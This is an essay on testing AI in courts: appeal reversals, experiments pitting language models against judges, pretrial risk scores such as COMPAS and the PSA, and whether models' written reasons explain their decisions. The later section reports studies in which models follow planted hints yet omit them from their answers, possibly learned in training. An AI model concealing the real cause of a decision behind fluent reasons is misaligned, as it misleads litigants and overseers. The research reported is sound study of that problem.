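A higher court officially confirms an error when it reverses a decision, but a decision left standing is much weaker evidence that it was correct. Suppose a system issues 1,000 decisions, the losing side appeals 40, and the higher court reverses four. Then 99.6 per cent of the decisions stand, although the court found an error in one in ten of those it examined. In some of the other 960 cases, the losing side missed the court's letter or could not afford a lawyer. Appeal courts also often defer to the first judge, so they may uphold a decision they would not have made themselves.

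The higher court may contradict itself too. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) draws on the case of Momčilo Perišić, once the highest-ranking officer of the Yugoslav army. In 2011 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him of aiding and abetting crimes by Bosnian Serb forces. Its Appeals Chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that he had "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. In another case a year later, the same chamber held that the law did not require specific direction. If appeal is the standard, the trial judges' reading of the law was wrong in 2013 and right in 2014.

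### Fidelity to the law

Perišić's case was the basis for a series of experiments on whether judges follow the law. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal closely modelled on it. Some judges received a real precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal. His attitude was meant to be legally irrelevant, but the rates at which judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent, while the precedent had no detectable effect.

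Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 31 US federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, reports that precedent also barely affected 299 judges in seven countries who decided the same type of case.

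Posner and Saran gave the experiment's materials to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model, but had to summarise the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it. They ran each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant 25 times. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. Overall, the defendant's character did not significantly affect the model's decisions.

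The precedent had a limited effect. The model upheld 98 per cent of convictions when the precedent supported them and about 76 per cent when it opposed them. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, perhaps because appeal courts usually affirm and the model's training texts reflect that. Telling the model to take sympathy into account, as real judges often do, did not make its decisions more favourable to the sympathetic defendant. When they later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 results changed. Several newer models did react to the defendant's character, but not consistently, and in 12 of 14 further tests the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

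Whether GPT-4o did better than the judges depends on what judges should do. Legal formalists believe a judge should apply the established law even if the result seems unfair, and on that view the model did better. Legal realists believe morality and policy also influence judges, and many of them think this is often good because it prevents absurd or unjust results. If so, the judges' departures from precedent may have been a strength. Posner and Saran see no objective standard that could settle the dispute.

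They do lean towards the judges, arguing that the model decided like the students and few people would prefer students on the bench. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students may be worse judges overall and still be better at disregarding a defendant's character. Realism doesn't fully justify the judges' decisions either. The judges upheld the sympathetic man's conviction more often when the precedent favoured him than when it did not, which is hard to defend on any theory, although with only 31 judges the difference may be due to chance. Three judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite of their own decision.

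Formalists cannot simply count the judges' departures from the precedent as errors, because it was only persuasive and judges could lawfully decline to follow it.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the exercise with a more ordinary case and a newer model, GPT-5. They took the case from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, for which Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave it to 61 federal judges. A woman was severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and the judge must choose which state's law governs her damages. Nebraska law would give her $750,000 for pain, disfigurement and similar harm, while Kansas law at the time capped the sum at $250,000. Some participants had to apply Wyoming's rule, which prescribes the law of the place of the accident. Others had to apply South Dakota's standard, which prescribes the law of the state with the "most significant relationship"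 to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both friends lived.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while 52 per cent of the judges did. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party. The judges did seem to dislike the cap, because 31 per cent of them applied Kansas law, whereas 46 per cent would have done so if they had all given the expected answer.

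Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. Under it, judges consider where the injury and the conduct that caused it took place, where the parties live, and where their relationship is centred. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. The experiment counts that as an error, but it may be a legitimate use of the discretion the standard gives judges. Wyoming's rule requires judges to apply the law of the state where the accident happened, so a judge who applied any other state's law either made a mistake or refused to follow the rule.

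The distinction also matters for testing. The older GPT-4.1 chose the expected law in every run under South Dakota's standard and in none under Wyoming's rule, apparently because it always picked the law of the state where the parties lived. Its overall score of 50 per cent, taken alone, looks like guessing.

### Which cases have a usable standard?

An arithmetic problem has a correct answer that anyone can check. For example, simple interest of 8 per cent a year on €1,900 for 90 days is €37.48. Most deadlines can be checked in the same way. If a debtor has 30 days to respond and the reply arrives on day 31, it is late. This no longer holds once the law allows extra time for a good excuse, because somebody must then decide what a good excuse is.

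Decisions about undisputed debts can also be tested, but only against a narrow standard. A tester can check whether the court delivered the warning, whether the 30 days passed, and whether the debtor stayed silent. An order can meet all three conditions even if the debtor paid months ago, so the test shows that the court followed the procedure, not that the debtor owed the money. There is a right answer to whether the debtor paid, and a bank statement may provide it, but only if someone puts it in the file.

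Posner and Saran would confine AI judges to disputes of this mechanical kind, and only where there is social consensus for it and human judges can review the results. Even disputes about the meaning of words are harder. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions a federal appeals judge who consulted an AI model on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) opposes such uses and argues that language models are not yet fit for judges' chambers. No later event will show whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, so a tester has to take a side in the dispute before grading the model's answer.

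Sentencing and open standards such as reasonableness have no single correct answer to test against. One judge may give a burglar 12 months and another 18 without either breaking the law. Judges' sentences are also an imperfect benchmark. In Spamann's experiment, an arbitrary sentence length that the researchers planted in the materials influenced the judges more than precedent did. A tester can still identify some answers as wrong, such as a sentence above the legal maximum or one that changes with the defendant's name. For other answers, the test measures only agreement with judges, and the court should publish the result as a rate of agreement, next to the rate at which the judges agreed with one another.

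## How reliable are risk scores, and do judges catch their errors?

Researchers know more about the reliability of risk scores than of any other court software, because they can compare the scores with later arrests and missed hearings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort this research by three questions: how well the tools predict, whether they predict better than people, and what changes when judges see the scores. The first two questions are separate because a tool can predict fairly well and still do no better than judges.

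### How well the tools predict

Most studies report the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. In a review of nine sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. If a tool with an AUC of 0.7 scores one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, it will rank them the wrong way round about three times in ten. The scores carry information, but the evidence is too weak to show which tool is best or how well one would work outside the place where it was tested.

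A judge who reads "high risk of violence" will want to know how often that label turns out to be right, which the AUC does not show. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates it from two quantities. One is the base rate π, the share of all defendants who will be arrested for a violent offence if released. The other is the likelihood ratio, LR, which compares how often the tool flags those people with how often it flags everyone else:

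- LR = share of future violent offenders flagged / share of all others flagged
- share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for violence. A tool flags 12 of those 30, or 40 per cent, and 97 of the other 970, or 10 per cent. Its likelihood ratio, the first rate divided by the second, is 4. Only 12 of the 109 people it flags, or 11 per cent, would be arrested for violence. For half of the flags to be right, the ratio would have to be about 32. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of 2 to 6, and that in most American jurisdictions 2 to 5 per cent of defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial. Rescaling the scores cannot raise the ratio to the level needed, because it leaves people in the same order.

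The estimate of 2 to 6 rests largely on data from one Florida county and on AUC figures for other tools. The base rates come from released defendants, and the people judges detained may have been more dangerous. Pollanen replies that even a base rate of 6 per cent would require a likelihood ratio of about 16. As with OxRec's flags for violence, a low share of correct flags does not make the scores wrong. A defendant with an 11 per cent risk is still nearly four times as likely to be arrested for violence as the average defendant in the example.

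Unequal policing can make a flag even less informative for one group. Many tools count items on a person's record, such as earlier arrests, and heavily policed people have more of these. Pollanen illustrates the effect with a simplified model of two hypothetical groups that commit violence at the same rate. Each risk marker appears in 15 per cent of non-violent people in the first group and 35 per cent in the second. Under the same scoring rule, 64 per cent of flags are correct in the first group, compared with 11 per cent in the second.

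### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, the American tool whose maker keeps its formula largely secret, scores people from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They matched the scores with court and jail records by name and date of birth. For 7,214 people scored before trial, they had enough data to see who was arrested again within two years.

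Among defendants who were not arrested again, 45 per cent of black people had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white people. Among those who were arrested again, 28 per cent of black people and 48 per cent of white people had received a low score. COMPAS was therefore more likely to overestimate the risk of black defendants and underestimate that of white defendants.

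The developer, Northpointe, answered that the tool was right about equally often for both groups, according to ProPublica's response to the company. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest, so the label implied roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. This is a simple form of calibration. Full calibration would require the rates to match at every score.

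Both sides could be right because the groups had different base rates. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect for a tool whose two labels mean exactly the same thing in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Labelled higher risk | 750 | 250 |
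| Of these, reoffend | 450 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 250 | 750 |
| Of these, reoffend | 50 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Group A has more people in the higher-risk category, and 40 per cent of the people in that category do not reoffend, so more of its harmless members get the wrong label. A court could make the error rates more equal by using a different cut-off for each group, but then the same label would mean different levels of risk. The tool cannot satisfy both standards unless the base rates are equal or it never errs.

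Northpointe measured how likely a person labelled high risk is to reoffend, which a judge would want to know. ProPublica measured the chance that concerns a defendant, that someone who will not reoffend gets the label anyway. More testing can't settle which measure should count for more. It is also unclear how much of the difference in base rates reflects behaviour, since new arrests depend partly on where the police look.

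According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made an error in constructing its dataset that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting the error changes the 63 and 59 per cent figures on which Northpointe's argument relied, but has little effect on the error rates behind ProPublica's main finding.

Neither the original analysis nor the correction required the formula. Northpointe had told ProPublica some of the factors, such as education and employment, but not how it calculated the scores. The scores and later records were enough to measure the errors in each group, but not to explain the difference.

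A tool can also pass a fairness test for race and fail one for sex. Of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk, 61.2 per cent reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 per cent of the women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate risk assessment for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Newer models can have similar faults. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) tested four types of model to see whether the same predicted probability meant the same thing for black and white people. Three failed, but these were research models, not tools that courts use.

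### Tools compared with people

In a 2018 study, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave lay people recruited online short descriptions of defendants and asked them to predict who would reoffend. The participants did about as well as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the study's design raised their accuracy, because they learned immediately whether each answer was right. In studies without this feedback, people were considerably less accurate. The participants also saw only a few relevant facts, whereas a judge has to find the relevant facts in police reports, victims' statements and other material.

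Judges did worse in Kleinberg and colleagues' study of New York bail decisions. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges detained additional people from all levels of risk, not just the next most dangerous. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and detain low-risk people accused of serious ones.

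The researchers then simulated letting their own algorithm make the decisions. It could have cut crime, which they measured mainly by missed hearings, by up to 24.7 per cent without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the data with weaker assumptions about judges' aims and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Letting an algorithm decide where those mistakes occurred improved the results, but whether letting it decide every case was better depended on how bad one considers each type of error.

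These results are the best argument for deferring to a score, but they come from algorithms that researchers built for the purpose. The simpler tools that courts use may not do as well.

### The trial in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, uses nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal history. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a hearing, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these into a recommendation. Using data from a real-world experiment, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) calculates that the recommendations were about 54 per cent accurate.

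*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The court commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the PSA in a random half of first hearings. With or without it, the commissioner, a judicial officer, then chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail.

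Frequent agreement with a risk score is weak evidence that judges defer to it if they would usually have made the same decision anyway. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Commissioners made the decision the PSA recommended in 75.5 per cent of cases when they saw the recommendation and 69.9 per cent when they did not, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate for judges who saw the recommendations, but that is the rate for hearings without the PSA.

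Nobody knows how defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it, but random assignment still let the researchers test whether the PSA improved decisions by comparing the two halves. Suppose that each half has 1,000 defendants, and that 600 in the first half and 620 in the second get a signature bond and stay out of trouble. Because defendants were assigned at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The second half must therefore have about 20 fewer unnecessary cash bail decisions, although nobody can tell which defendants received them.

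Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly improve commissioners' decisions, whether judged by missed hearings, new crimes or violent crimes. The final report by Griffin and colleagues reached a similar result. The PSA did change some decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45 per cent received a signature bond with the PSA, compared with 58 per cent without it. But 28 per cent of defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

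Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations but are sure of neither. The PSA may have been poor at predicting who would miss hearings in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed them at similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect, in which case even a perfect score would have achieved little. They estimate that bail could change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of defendants.

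The PSA would probably have done worse without the commissioners. The trial never used the PSA alone to decide a case, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its results. Following every PSA recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail and more errors overall in predicting violent crime. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts as the PSA, was also harsher than the commissioners.

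Whether the commissioners' decisions were better than the PSA alone depends on how bad each type of error is. For missed hearings, the commissioners' decisions were clearly better if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly granting a signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below these thresholds, neither was clearly better at any value the researchers tested.

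### The same tool in Utah

A second trial of the PSA produced a very different pattern of disagreement. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges decided from the file, without a hearing or seeing the defendant in person. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in about 58 per cent of cases when they had not seen it and 52 per cent when they had.

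In most of these disagreements, the PSA recommended release without bail and the judge required cash bail. Judges did so in about 80 per cent of the cases with that recommendation when they had not seen it, and in 72 per cent when they had. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the recommendations were harsher than the commissioners' decisions. Following the PSA would therefore have meant more cash bail in Wisconsin and much less in Utah.

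The Utah recommendations did have some predictive value. Among defendants released by judges who had not seen the PSA, 9.8 per cent of those it would have recommended releasing were arrested again within two years, compared with 17.4 per cent of those it would not. A judge who knew this would have had some reason to take the recommendation seriously, though more than four in five of the defendants it would not have recommended releasing had no new arrest.

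Seeing the PSA made the judges more lenient, so whether it improved their decisions depends on how much harm unnecessary cash bail does. Imai and colleagues argue that a risk score is an incomplete guide because it predicts what a person will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would prevent it. A high-risk person may be equally likely to offend with or without bail.

### Do judges override the right scores?

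Courts often treat the judge's power to disagree as the safeguard against a bad score. In *State v. Loomis*, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores at sentencing but not to let them determine the sentence. But overriding a tool reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a tool makes the wrong recommendation in 30 of 100 cases, and a judge overrides 20 recommendations at random. On average, the judge corrects six errors and creates 14 new ones, which raises the total to 38.

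In Dane County, showing commissioners the recommendation did not make them measurably better at overriding it correctly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang that compared 62 American bail judges. Some outperformed the algorithm. They were less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult, which suggests that they used relevant facts the algorithm lacked. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to detain people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

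Overrides can also introduce bias. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges' departures from its advice correlated with defendants' age, marital status and employment. The departures were usually lenient, but black defendants got longer sentences. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, there were shorter sentences and less imprisonment, but slightly more reoffending. Whether the departures were mistakes depends partly on how one weighs less punishment against more reoffending.

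The evidence suggests that judges defer blindly to risk scores less than many lawyers fear. In courtroom studies, judges in Wisconsin, Utah and Virginia often overrode the tools, and in Virginia the tool's influence declined over time. MacKenzie (2026), a retired American judge, writes in *AI Evidence and Due Process* that algorithms shape the outcome in the "substantial majority" of cases where people use them, but the courtroom studies do not support so broad a claim. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing a score.

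A small average effect can still decide the outcome for some people. PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. The official called it "a close call", decided to go along with the PSA, and ordered a signature bond. The research covers only a few American tools, and judges elsewhere may behave differently, especially where an institution encourages its staff to adopt the score, as the Dutch probation organisations sometimes did.

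Some places have had better results after introducing a score. According to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants without an increase in missed hearings or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time and was already using a different risk tool. A 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. The meta-analysis rated this evidence as weak because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

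The claim that human review makes a decision aid safe therefore has little support. Judges limit the damage from a harsh tool if they ignore much of its advice, as in Dane County, but this is different from finding its errors. The clearest counterexample is the Dutch OxRec tool, where probation officers reviewed every score and still did not notice the defects. A score that is one category too low rarely looks obviously wrong in a single file.

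### What a judge would need to know

A judge who cannot see which facts a risk score already includes does not know whether to adjust it for a particular fact. Suppose the man in the burglary case, with his 55 per cent risk, has just found a steady job, and that such a job halves the odds of reoffending. If the score does not include the job, the judge should lower the estimate to about 38 per cent. If it does, the estimate should stay at 55 per cent, because lowering it would count the job twice.

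A judge can catch some errors in a risk score without a full explanation of the formula. In Utah, the PSA report lists the nine inputs and the past events behind them, so a judge can spot a conviction that belongs to someone else. Manchanda and colleagues cite such data errors and unusual facts about a case as reasons to let people override an algorithm. An override for either reason is easier to defend than one based on a general impression of the defendant, and another judge can check it later.

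The judge also needs to know what the score predicts, over what period, and how often people with the same score went on to do it. MacKenzie argues that defendants should get similar information: an independent validation on people like them, error rates by group, the conditions the developer designed the tool for, and the name of someone who takes responsibility for using its output. MacKenzie considers the source code "the wrong target", because it does not show how well the tool performs in practice. For instance, a judge in Broward County who knew the figures for men and women could have given less weight to a woman's high score without knowing the formula.

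Pollanen proposes that each report carry a warning that a flag for violence is correct about one time in nine, and that courts would have to detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence. A court should replace these general estimates with its own, because both the base rate and the tool's performance vary by place. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) is an example of the local study needed. The claim about detaining nine people also assumes that detention would prevent the offence rather than delay it.

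Judges cannot tell from these findings whether their own overrides are any good. Lay people predicted better when they learned the results of their predictions, which suggests that judges might benefit from learning what happened to the people they released against a tool's advice. They would still not learn whether the people they detained against its advice would have behaved well. To find that out, a court needs to compare judges or run a randomised trial like the one in Dane County. Until it has such evidence for its own tool and judges, it has no good reason to assume that either following or overriding the score is safer.

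## Do a language model's written reasons explain its decision?

A risk score reaches the judge as a number, perhaps with a list of inputs. A language model can add several pages of reasons in good legal prose, but it can write equally fluent reasons for the opposite result if asked. Its reasons can therefore seem to explain a decision whether or not they do.

A lawyer can read a language model's written reasons alongside the case file and judge whether they support the decision in law, but cannot tell by reading whether those reasons produced the decision.

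Suppose the customer with the €1,900 bill disputes it in court and a language model drafts the judgment. According to the draft, she still owes the money because her bank statement shows a payment to a different company. That reason may be legally sound, but the actual cause of the result may be the letterhead of the creditor's law firm, which usually wins. The model might have accepted the same statement if the letterhead had been different. Conversely, a draft that rejected her defence because her letter was rude might give the actual cause, but that reason would be legally worthless.

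When lawyers rate a model's explanations, they usually don't test whether the explanations reflect how the model reached its decision. For *Vichara* (2026), which presents a system that predicts and explains Indian appeal judgments, three practising advocates rated 100 explanations on measures such as clarity and usefulness. An explanation could get full marks on these measures even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that in law, such an unfaithful explanation can suggest principled reasoning while hiding a biased or arbitrary pattern.

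### How INACIA gives its reasons

*INACIA* (Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of the same name for Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, an audit court that rules on the misuse of federal money. The system's language model reads a complaint, often about a public contract, searches the law and the court's earlier decisions, and drafts a recommendation. A staff auditor decides what to keep, and a panel of judges rules on the case, so INACIA is a decision aid. An auditor takes about 30 hours per case, at a cost of roughly $1,750, while INACIA takes less than 20 minutes and costs about $10, not counting the human review.

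Metikoš and Van Domselaar use INACIA as their example of a specific explanation because its output includes grounds for the result in the individual case. In one case, the output stated that a complaint about an auction held by Brazil's environmental agency was of public interest because the alleged irregularities, if confirmed, could harm the treasury and restrict competition.

INACIA produces its reasons differently in different parts of the same document. To assess whether a complaint is likely to succeed, the model labels each allegation as grounded in law, not grounded in law or inconclusive, and then gives the whole complaint one of these labels. The developers instructed it to write a paragraph of reasons before the overall label. Since a language model calculates each word from the words before it, the paragraph can influence that label. But the model has already labelled the individual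 allegations when it starts the paragraph, so the reasons may have no effect on the overall label.

Fixed rules in the program, not the model, decide urgency. The model searches the file for a signed contract or an event that has halted the contract, and if it finds either, the rules reject the claim of urgency. The program then gives the model the result and the rules, and the model writes the reasons. Although these reasons are written after the decision, they are easier to verify than the ones on the merits, because anyone who has the program's rules can compare the text with them. Whether a system writes its reasons before or after its decision is therefore a poor guide to whether they are faithful.

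Pereira and colleagues say that auditors can follow INACIA's reasoning to understand its decisions, but their experiments did not test this. They compared its recommendations with those of human auditors in 122 closed cases. On average, INACIA's drafts contained about 40 per cent of the points the auditors had made. GPT-4 made the comparison, and an auditor checked its scores on only five examples. Even a perfect score would have shown only that INACIA's output matched the auditors'.

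### Planting a cause and looking for it in the reasons

Researchers can't simply inspect a large neural network to find the cause of an answer, so they test a model's written reasons by adding a possible cause and checking whether the reasons mention it. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the change, and reasons that don't mention it are incomplete.

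*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports this test on 12 reasoning models, which write a long working text before they answer. All were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. They answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with six kinds of hint. One hint was that a professor favoured a certain answer, and another was that the model had given this answer before. The hint changed the answer in about 10,300 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best. Models acknowledged the professor's opinion in 53.9 per cent of cases and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent.

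These rates are rough because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A court would publish the judgment but probably not the model's working text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined these two kinds of text separately in 10,506 instances where the same models had followed a misleading hint.

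| Where the hint appears | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working text and answer | 32.4% |
| Working text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

About two thirds of the answers did not mention the hint, though most of the working texts did. The models differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times and never mentioned it in its answers. The kind of hint mattered too. When it was a professor's opinion, the models mentioned it only in the working text in 38.7 per cent of cases, compared with 62.7 per cent when it was information they should not have had, such as a leaked answer key. Young suspects that this results from training. If developers reward only the final answer, a model may learn to leave out whatever would look suspicious there.

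The count relied on keywords such as "professor", "source" and "evaluation". Such words can appear by chance, especially in a long working text, and a keyword search misses paraphrases, so some of the gap may come from the counting method. The hints were also cruder than anything in an ordinary case file. The nearest equivalent in a criminal court may be the sentence the prosecutor requests. A model could follow that request closely while giving reasons that mention only the offence and the offender.

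*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the whole method on the ground that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. A hint might, for instance, make a model give more weight to a certain argument, and the model might then really decide on the basis of that argument. The evidence comes from three small models, but the objection is sound. It is little help to a litigant, however. If a party's surname made the model give more weight to the other side's contract clause, a judgment that discussed only the clause would leave out the fact the party would most want to contest.

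### Does the result depend on the law the model cites?

Legal reasons name a statute or a precedent, so they can be tested more specifically. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of a case the same and changed the law. In one test, they gave a model the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether they showed a violation of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. They then gave it the same facts and asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. If the model applies the article it names, its verdict should often change.

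The seven open-weight models in the study named the right law in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their outputs. Their verdicts changed much less reliably, in 30.0 to 76.7 per cent of cases across the human rights test and a similar test using US Supreme Court opinions. Some of those changes were noise, because rewording the question alone changed 13.8 to 23.3 per cent of verdicts in the human rights cases.

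An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts may violate both articles or neither. In a further test, on confidentiality agreements, Sadhu and colleagues therefore singled out 12 cases in which the two correct answers differed. Every verdict in these cases should have changed, but only 50.0 to 66.7 per cent did.

If a model gives the same verdict twice when the correct answers differ, one verdict is wrong, so this part of the study measures legal mistakes as well as unfaithful reasons. Another part replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answer in at most 21.7 per cent of cases. This is weak evidence, because the surrounding text may have contained all the model needed, and a lawyer might have given the same answer. The margins of error are also wide, with about 30 cases per test. The results are enough to reject the assumption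 that a correct citation proves that the model's answer depended on it. However, the models tested were fairly small, so the results do not give a rate of unfaithful reasons for the strongest models.

### The same case, decided again

If a model's written reasons explained its decision, the same case file should lead to the same result each time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 disputes from US federal appeals courts in which a judge had dissented. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme condensed each case to five paragraphs, changed the names, and asked each of three models 20 times which side should win, with randomness in word choice turned off as far as possible. Claude 3.5 gave both answers on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent.

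Running a model 20 times will not always reveal that its answers are unstable. A model that decides for one side in 95 per cent of runs will give the same answer 20 times in a row about 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20 = 0.358). A litigant sees only one judgment, so cannot detect the instability.

A legal expert then read pairs of opposing answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound legal analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed only in how the model had weighed the arguments. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary. When a model upheld the restriction, it found that the restriction went no further than necessary, and when it ruled for the other side, it found that the restriction went too far. Either set of reasons could have supported a judgment, but neither could explain why the model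 had ruled that way in a particular run, because the file and the question had not changed.

The models date from 2024 and the cases were hard enough to divide the judges, so the percentages do not describe how a current model handles routine claims. Newer models have been far more stable on an easier question. Posner and Saran found that GPT-5 chose the expected law in all 200 runs of the car accident case, as did Gemini 3 Pro, and they saw no logical errors in GPT-5's reasons. But that experiment had an intended answer. A case that splits a panel of judges is a harder test of stability, and there are good reasons for both sides.

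### Facts that should not matter

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden influences in criminal sentencing. They started with 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, producing 177,100 versions. The changed facts concerned either people, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or education, or procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where the fact could be legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation may be in a bribery case.

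Sixteen models then sentenced the defendants. Hu and colleagues measured how often the result changed and whether sentences moved consistently in one direction, which they call bias. The second measure is more informative because a model's results may also change by chance. They found both problems across the models, and the biases were stronger for personal characteristics. Newer and larger models did not do significantly better.

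The models whose sentences came closer to those the judges gave were also more biased. They may have learned the judges' habits along with the law. If so, training them to match past sentences more closely would make the bias worse.

Tests of this kind can also support a model's stated reasons. Posner and Saran report that in the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o's reasons often acknowledged the defendant's sympathetic traits but dismissed them as irrelevant. Its decisions did not depend significantly on those traits. Comparing the decisions makes the model's claim credible, because a language model can write that a trait is irrelevant whether or not that is true.

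### How good are the judgments as legal writing?

It is easier to test whether the reasons support the result, and Brazil's exams for judicial posts can be used for this. Candidates must write legal analyses and complete judgments, and the examiners publish official marking schemes. *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 74 questions from eight of these exams, held between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen of the questions required a full civil or criminal judgment. In one, a company owed 200,000 reais in unpaid contributions, and the candidate had to rule on each disputed point, from the court's jurisdiction to the limitation period.

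The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 6.97 out of 10. Across all models, the average was 3.89 for civil judgments, 4.39 for criminal judgments and 4.68 for the other questions.

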